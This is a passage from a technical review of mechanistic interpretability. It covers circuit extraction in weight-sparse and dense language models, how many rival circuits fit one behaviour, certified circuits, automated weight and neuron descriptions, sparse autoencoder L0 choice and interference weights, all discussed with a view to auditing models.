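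Other findings were more robust. Several training methods ranked the same by circuit size under different ways of extracting the circuits. Sheng and Fu also studied proofs that combine two rules. They ablated the nodes that were in the circuit for the combined task but not in those for the separate rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. Extraction can therefore identify parts that matter for a behaviour even when the exact list of parts depends on the method.

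Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking method, and the overlap expected by chance. Without these details, a second audit team couldn't tell a real disagreement from a difference in procedure.

### Factorising the weights instead

Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues that approximates a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, avoids training a mask. It chooses the factors $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's outputs on typical inputs $h$:

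$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\|hW-hAB\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked. On examples they didn't use for the ranking, they replace the other units with their averages to test whether the selected units are sufficient, then replace the selected units to test whether they are necessary. They don't search over masks for the lowest loss, which leaves less opportunity to exploit the ablation. For this reason, Drori expects circuits from such estimates to be more faithful, but adds that someone should check.

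Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with sparse factors and compared the result with transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. At the same language-modelling loss, the sparse factors needed fewer connections to reach the same sufficiency and necessity on all four tasks. The factors also needed only a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for the transcoders. The advantage in circuit size held with zero ablation and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

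Two control experiments show that sparsity, rather than splitting the matrix alone, reduces the number of connections needed. Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, once with a standard decomposition and once with a random one. Both sets of dense factors needed more connections than the sparse factors to achieve the same results.

The two factors can have fewer connections than a transcoder and still have many. With half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, they have about 1.2 million in total. A related experiment used about 770 units per layer, and at that number each unit would have about 1,500 connections on average. By comparison, the four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections in total. Yan and colleagues inspected six high-ranking units from a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers,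 quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax and names.

An auditor would also have to check the factorisation itself, because Yan and colleagues test the circuits against the factorised model, which only approximates the original. Fine-tuning lowered the loss of the fully factorised GPT-2 Small by 0.46. But two models with the same average loss may still give different answers on some inputs, or reach the same answers by different computations. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic, gives an example of the latter, in which a transcoder can reproduce the outputs of a toy model of the absolute-value function by a different mechanism.

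The L0 constraint also does not single out one pair of factors. Yan and colleagues say that the units can depend on the starting point, the sample of text and the permitted number of connections, and that the method is not guaranteed to cover rare cases that matter for safety. They advise using it alongside tests of behaviour, and not "as a certificate of understanding or safety".

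## How many circuits fit the same behaviour

Best-subset selection finds the true variables only if no other subset explains the signal equally well. Similarly, different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well, even in a network with only two internal nodes.

### Two nodes with the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest case. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

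$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B.$$

Either node is enough on its own, because the output still equals $X$ if we ablate the other by setting it to 0. Asking for the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone. Swapping the two nodes leaves the model unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

In regression, an exact copy of a true variable reduces the identifiability margin to zero, and more data can't tell the two apart. But a researcher studying a network can also force a node to a chosen value and see how the output changes:

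| Test | Full model | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Circuit $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forcing node $A$ to 1 changes the full model's output but has no effect in circuit $B$, where $A$ is ablated. Only the larger circuit, which keeps both nodes, matches the model in every row, so the interventions restore a unique answer.

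A strong L0 penalty makes the two single-node circuits tie again. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 equally often, and a researcher gives equal weight to five tests: no intervention, and forcing each node to 0 or to 1. Each single-node circuit is then wrong 20 percent of the time, while the circuit with both nodes is never wrong. If the penalty per node is between 0.2 and 0.5, the two single-node circuits tie for the lowest sum of error rate and penalty.

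The necessity test that OpenAI's researchers used on sparse models would also reveal the problem here. Deleting either $A$ or $B$ alone from the full model changes nothing, so each fails the test. But this example is easy because we know where the duplicate is. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only on some inputs, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

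### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits that produce the same behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

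Most of these circuits also had many possible readings as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat activations above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So although interventions gave a unique answer in the two-node example, they don't always do so.

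As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently.

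XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit needs to get very few cases right to match the behaviour. A language task has far more varied inputs, which should rule out some alternative circuits, but a language model also has far more parts that could form them.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the same behaviour. They trained a mask on the edges between attention heads and MLP layers, then trained a second mask with an extra penalty for each edge it shared with the first. This resembles the uniqueness test in regression, but the mask search provides no lower bound, so it can find alternative circuits but can't prove that none exist.

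On the task of naming one of two friends, which Bhaskar and colleagues also used, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the correct name higher on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges found in at least one circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits had accuracies above 91 percent and overlaps between 5 and 11 percent.

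Across 20 runs that differed only in their random starting points, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. The extra penalty therefore isn't the main reason for the low overlap.

Both circuits also passed a necessity test. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept all the other edges, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly below chance. Removing one circuit leaves more than 90 percent of the other in place, but accuracy probably falls because the removal also takes out the few edges they share. The circuits from many runs had 11 edges in common, and those edges alone reached more than 90 percent accuracy.

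Three of those edges were enough for 86.7 percent accuracy. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and a late attention head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. A researcher who tested the edges one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the further loss of accuracy from removing a second must come through other routes that these edges feed.

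Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no indispensable part. When they prohibited all three edges, they found no circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the whole task. They did find accurate circuits when they searched separately for each of two sentence patterns within the task, which differ in the order of the names. Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour. For the whole task, a small shared core with many interchangeable edges around it seems a better description than two unrelated mechanisms.

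The search may also have created some of the rival circuits. The masks only had to make the correct name more likely than the wrong one, and the researchers set the outputs of removed edges to zero. Drori's test with a nonsense rule showed that a search of this kind can create a mechanism the full model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare circuits trained only to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between runs was 6 percent for the first objective and 34 percent for the second. Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour seems to reduce the number of circuits that fit.

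### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that two circuits with little overlap can give the same answers as the full model. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The model adds up the contributions of its edges, without normalisation.
- Each edge has an approximately separate, additive effect on the scores of the possible answers.
- The full model's preferred answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and pruning changes every score by less than $\gamma/2$.
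- There are two sets of edges with little overlap whose total effects on the scores nearly match.

The conclusion follows almost immediately, because the third assumption keeps the preferred answer the same and the fourth supplies the two circuits. A supporting lemma gives a condition under which such sets must exist. It divides the possible total effects into bins. If the circuits outnumber the bins by enough, two dissimilar circuits must fall into the same bin.

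This condition is hard to meet. In the proof, a model the size of GPT-2 Small has 156 edges, one for each attention head and MLP layer, so it has fewer than $2^{156}$ possible circuits. The lemma's limit on the number of bins at least doubles with every score that has to match. With two candidate names per prompt, 78 prompts give 156 scores, which raise the limit to at least $2^{156}$. The limit then exceeds the number of circuits, so the condition fails. Rival circuits may still exist, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

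### Changing an answer with different neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in dense pretrained models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

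Smaller groups often had the same effect, and the smallest had between one and eight neurons. Often, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Cases in which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Cases with two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate groups were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's score led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation, but the neurons' effects were roughly additive, which would produce such a pattern. For example, if six neurons each shift the score by 2 and the lead is 3, any two of them can change the answer, which makes 15 minimal groups. If the lead is 11, all six are necessary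 and the group is unique.

The number of rivals in this test therefore depends partly on how large a push the answer needs, so finding several doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several complete mechanisms. The test could also have missed rivals, because it considered only 12 neurons per question and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

### Repeating the extraction

An auditor usually can't list every circuit that fits a behaviour, but can repeat the search and see whether the circuit changes. In their study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the example prompts 100 times and extracted a circuit each time. The average overlap was 0.561, about the same as for two seven-edge circuits that share five edges.

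One cause is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half the mean. When the effect was estimated with a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then uses these noisy scores to keep or drop each edge, so a small change in a score can add or remove an edge.

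Changing the method's settings could change the circuit even more. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the same method returned circuits with 28 and 10 edges that had only 3 edges in common. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither circuit fully accounted for the behaviour.

Instability can also come from too few prompts or from errors in the approximation, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good. Better estimates would reduce that kind of instability, but more prompts wouldn't help with an exact tie, like the one between $A$ and $B$. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

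### What Certified Circuits guarantees

The stability guarantee that Anani and colleagues prove for Certified Circuits depends on two settings. One is $p_{\text{del}}$, the probability of dropping each example from a random subsample, and the other is $\tau$, the share of subsamples that must agree on a component. The guarantee covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

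changes to the examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. The default values for image models are $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which give $r=1$. The guarantee then covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Larger sets of examples can support larger values, up to 59 in the experiments.

The formula works because about 60 percent of the subsamples have already dropped any given example, so removing that example doesn't change them. The share of subsamples that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95 percent to above 55 percent, which is still a majority.

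The theorem states that the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim, because it rules out a change from "include" to "exclude" but not from "include" to "undecided". Suppose the method selects a component whenever the subsample contains at least one of six particular examples. This happens in 95.3 percent of subsamples, so the component passes. Removing one of the six examples lowers the share to 92.2 percent. The component still has a large majority but misses the threshold, so a second run would leave it undecided.

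The guarantee also does not imply that the circuit is unique. In the two-node example, a method that always broke ties in favour of $A$ would return $A$ on every subsample and pass with complete agreement, although $B$ is just as good.

A certified circuit can also be unfaithful to the full model. On a set of difficult photographs, the image classifier ResNet-101 was right 7 percent of the time, while its certified circuits reached 94 percent. When a circuit is right and the full model is wrong, the circuit isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues present the higher accuracy as better generalisation, but each circuit is for one class and they test it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get every crocodile right.

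### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges but represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then part of it again, and has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five dense Pythia models.

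Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but the model does not seem to handle the two separately. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also improved performance on the other groups. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words, which suggests that the model represents both in the same way.

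A control experiment makes this more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the transformers used different components for each rule. Their procedure detected the difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist. But it couldn't reliably detect very small advantages on the main task, and it didn't test for differences inside a component or between token positions.

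They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each selected component, even those outside the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. An auditor should therefore test exactly the edges listed in a circuit's description.

The results fit the GPT-2 experiments fairly well, where intersecting many circuits also left a small core that performed most of the task. The uniqueness check may therefore be too strict if it requires that no other circuit of similar size work equally well. Two circuits that differ only in interchangeable edges could support the same audit conclusion. Drori's circuits failed more seriously because they disagreed on new prompts.

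### Whether an explanation has to be unique

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people change it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a dispute over a method for locating concepts in a network, in which the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the explanation still let them predict and control the model.

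This view suits an auditor looking for failures. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to find two errors in the full model, and these would still be errors if another circuit had also predicted them.

Uniqueness matters more when an auditor wants to show that a failure is absent. Suppose the output in the two-node example is a dangerous action. An auditor who had found only circuit $A$ would expect disabling $A$ to prevent the action, but $B$ would still trigger it. The pragmatic test would expose this error, but only if the auditor tried disabling $A$. When an audit finds several circuits, comparing their predictions on new inputs and interventions is more useful than counting their shared edges. Where the predictions disagree, an experiment can eliminate at least one of the circuits.

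*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view but adds that predictive success must be compared with a baseline. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. They did better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of copies of BERT with random weights. Without that comparison, their accuracy would have looked like evidence of what BERT had learned.

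### Rival circuits in weight-sparse models

Except for the two-node example, the rival circuits and neuron groups described above come from dense networks. None of these studies counts rivals in a weight-sparse transformer, so they don't show whether L0 training makes the problem better or worse.

A fixed limit on a network's connections may reduce the number of circuits that fit the same behaviour, because a second copy of a mechanism uses connections that could reduce the loss elsewhere. Small networks have fewer possible explanations when they learn several tasks, which is consistent with this argument. The argument concerns redundancy within one trained network. Another training run could still produce a different set of connections, but an auditor usually examines one particular network.

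Some redundancy survives sparse training, such as the duplicate attention channel in the bracket-counting model. Drori's conflicting circuits also came from a single sparse model, but some misrepresented it, so we can't infer from them how many competing faithful circuits it has.

For the simplest circuits, researchers could count the alternatives directly. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and therefore 4,096 subsets, the same number that Yavuz tested for each question. Testing them all would show whether smaller or separate groups of those nodes can do the task. To look for alternative circuits elsewhere in the network, researchers could repeat the search with a penalty on nodes already found, as Chen and colleagues did with edges. Running both tests on a dense model with the same pretraining loss would show whether sparse training reduces the number of alternative circuits.

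## Whether the surviving parts have meanings a person can check

When sparse training keeps a neuron, a researcher still has to find out what it responds to by proposing a meaning and testing it on text that played no part in the proposal. Best-subset selection in a regression doesn't require this step because the variables it keeps, such as age and dose, already have known meanings, and a reader can ask how the hospital measured them. No optimiser can remove the step for a neural network, since even a proof that the network had the fewest possible connections would not show what any of them means.

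### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the naming of single weights in MLP layers. Their program tries to describe when a weight matters:

1. It sets the weight to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each position in a body of text.
2. It collects the positions that account for 90 percent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
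3. A language model reads these examples and writes 100 short computer functions, each meant to return "true" exactly where the weight matters.
4. The program scores the functions and keeps the best one.

To score a function, the program runs the model with the weight switched on only where the function returns "true", and again with the weight on only where it returns "false". Recovery is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that the first run restores, and inverse is the share that the second run restores. The score is

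$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse}).$$

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If the first run has a loss of 2.002 and the second has a loss of 2.009, recovery is 0.8, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that always returned "true" would score 1 without describing anything, so the program rejects any function that is true at more than half of the positions. A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

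One weight leading into neuron 1203 in OpenAI's sparse Python model has a very simple description: the current token is "import" or "from". Its recovery is 100 percent and its inverse is 0.

Most weights do much worse. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that pass each of three versions of the test. In the strictest version, a weight's average score on ten new samples of text must reach the pass mark and be reliably above the score an uninformative description would get.

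| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent, which doesn't match any of these columns. On the strictest test, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the first sparse model and about 90 percent in the second remain unexplained.

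Some of the unexplained weights hardly affect the model, so their scores are mostly noise. But even among weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001, only about a quarter pass in the sparse models.

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. For every million MLP weight positions, the sparse model has about 18,000 unexplained weights if 98 percent of its MLP weights are zero, compared with 985,000 in the dense model. Nearly all of this difference comes from the zeros, because the sparse model would have only about 19,700 unexplained weights even if its surviving weights were no more readable than the dense model's.

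The pass rate also depends on which language model writes the descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four, and the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher rates. Models that write better descriptions may therefore explain more of these weights.

A richer language for the descriptions may also help. Most of the functions use a single token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function use up to eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83. The description of one input weight of a quotation-mark neuron in the same circuit still scored only 0.34, so a person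 can understand a circuit's overall behaviour without a good description of every weight in it.

Describing weights separately can reveal more than describing the neuron they feed, because the neuron's activation shows only the sum of their effects. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron seems to detect verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects at any one position. Some raise the neuron's activation on words such as "whispered", others lower it on "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops.

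Even a description that passes the test covers only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation. The new samples also came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so an auditor worried about rare or hostile inputs would need to repeat the test on those inputs.

### Few active neurons instead of few connections

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether activation sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Their Sparse Transformer has 8 active neurons in each of its five MLP layers, so an inspector needs to consider at most 40 for any one token.

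GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, described 100 randomly chosen neurons, each from the passages that activated it most. For each neuron, it then tried to sort 20 new passages into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that didn't, using only the description. Its average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, where guessing would give 0.5. For a dense model with the same loss, accuracy was 0.605. For a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one, it was 0.667, so the sparse model's extra width doesn't explain the result.

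An accuracy of 0.866 would be less impressive outside this balanced test. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and predictions based on its description are correct for 87 percent of active passages and 87 percent of silent ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the passages predicted to activate the neuron would actually do so. An auditor who wanted to use the description to detect when the neuron is active would need a much lower false positive rate.

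The circuits in this model are small enough for a person to examine and change each neuron. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent, and 11 neurons recover about 95 percent of that probability. One of them responds to hunger. When the researchers set its activation to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This is better evidence for the neuron's meaning than a list of passages that activate it, because it shows how the neuron affects the output.

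Activation sparsity seems cheap in these small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and found that the loss was roughly proportional to

$$M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layers and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active in each. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. But the inspector gets readable neurons without the short list of connections that weight sparsity provides.

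### How many features should be active

For a model that is already trained, researchers can look for readable units other than neurons. An October 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts mixed together in neurons, approximate a vector of activations $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i,$$

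where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are directions learned from many examples, and only a few of the amounts $a_i$ are nonzero for any one token. At the token "Canada", the active directions might ideally stand for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Each direction with its amount is called a latent. The L0 of an autoencoder is the average number of active latents per token, so it counts activations and not weights.

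If the directions were fixed, choosing the latents for one token would be best-subset selection, with the directions as columns. But the autoencoder also learns the directions, so setting the wrong limit on the number of active latents can change what the directions mean.

Suppose half of all inputs contain only concept A, and the other half contain both A and B. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input. With one latent for A and one for B, it misses a concept whenever both are present. If the second latent instead stands for A and B combined, the autoencoder reproduces every input perfectly, so its error is lower even though no latent stands for B alone.

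Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this effect with artificial data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average:

- With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned the true features.
- With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while an autoencoder with the correct features and the same limit had an error of 4.88.
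- With L0 set to 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct set of directions isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training would move away from it even if it started there. When they raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

Setting L0 too low can be worse than setting it too high, as with subset size in regression. But a variable wrongly included in a regression still has its own name, whereas a researcher has to name a latent that mixes several features and may notice only the feature that contributes most.

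Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, if there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the learned directions overlap least, because directions that mix some of the same concepts tend to be similar. This method identified the correct value in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, its result agreed with the L0 at which the latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too low an L0.

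An autoencoder may fail to recover a model's neurons even when its L0 is set correctly. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the output of one layer of their Sparse Transformer, where they knew that exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons could contribute, and gave it 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The average similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An auditor who relies on either kind of network therefore needs evidence that its units are the ones the model uses, as well as good descriptions of them.

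### Readable neurons in ordinary models

Several researchers now argue that the neurons of ordinary language models are readable as they are, which, if true, weakens the case for costly sparse training. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

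Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks many neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures because researchers misread how they had grown. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated unless you know how they are linked.

The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as a single job. Even a small remainder could matter to an auditor, since 2 to 4 percent of the poles in a model with a million neurons is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

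The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has more easily checked results. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

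*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its output is the same each time. The 1 percent figure doesn't rule out neurons that add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

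These findings are compatible with the very low pass rates for weights in dense models. A neuron in a dense model adds up thousands of inputs, so the total can have a clear meaning even if no single input does. The findings are harder to reconcile with the score of 0.605 for dense neurons in the study by Korznikov and colleagues. That study used a tiny model and gave GPT-4o-mini only the passages that activated each neuron most, whereas Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron. Nobody has compared sparse and dense models at a large scale with the same describer and test, so it is unclear how much of sparsity's advantage would remain in such a comparison.

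Compression can produce neurons that mix unrelated functions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had eight times as many neurons. Each dense neuron typically combined about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to cues for parts of the body, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. But this small layer had to copy a much larger one, and a layer that learns language directly may divide the work among its neurons differently.

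A model may use too many neurons for a person to check, even if each one is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An auditor couldn't read through 286,000 neurons to explain one token, even with a perfect description of each. The study did not test whether 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job.

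Descriptions of ordinary neurons are already useful for narrower tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. Tasks like these don't need sparse training because they require only a few informative neurons, not an account of the whole model.

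### Large connections that do no work

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, the connections between neurons may be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress information in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons, because the need for compression is much greater there. Neurons in different layers communicate through this stream. If Linsefors is right, sparse training may do more to make the connections readable than to make the neurons readable.

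Signals that share too few channels interfere with each other. Suppose a stream with two channels must carry three unrelated signals, each a direction of length 1. Three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. If they are spaced evenly, the dot product of any two is −0.5, so a neuron that reads one signal also receives half of each of the others with the sign reversed. Anyone who calculated the connections would find these links, although they serve no purpose in the model.

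Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls the direct connections in a rewritten one-layer transformer "virtual weights". It estimates each weight's effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without the weight.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it helped, as there were helpful and harmful weights at every size. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest connections promote Arabic script. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were the useful ones.

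A large connection can have little effect when the rest of the model gives another token a much higher score. If a token's score is 10 below the highest, its probability is about 0.005 percent of the top token's. A connection that adds 3 to the score raises this to only 0.09 percent. Two large connections can also cancel. One feature activates on line breaks. Its largest positive inputs come from a token's position in the text, but a second set of position signals, arriving through attention, almost exactly offsets them. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

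Effectiveness was a better guide than size. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective ones generally did far less damage than removing the smallest. But moderately effective connections were a mix of helpful and harmful ones. About half of the sampled connections were helpful on average, so removing only the unhelpful ones would not make the model sparse.

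These results apply to virtual weights, which are products of several of the model's matrices, not to the individual parameters that training adjusts. Removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any one change in the parameters, and a network in sparse training can adapt to each removal. The results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues keep the wrong parameters when they retain the largest ones after each training step. The results do matter to an auditor who reads connections between the features of a dense model, because the auditor has to measure each connection's effect on actual text. That effect depends on the text, so a connection that other signals always outweigh in the training data could still change the answer to an unusual prompt.
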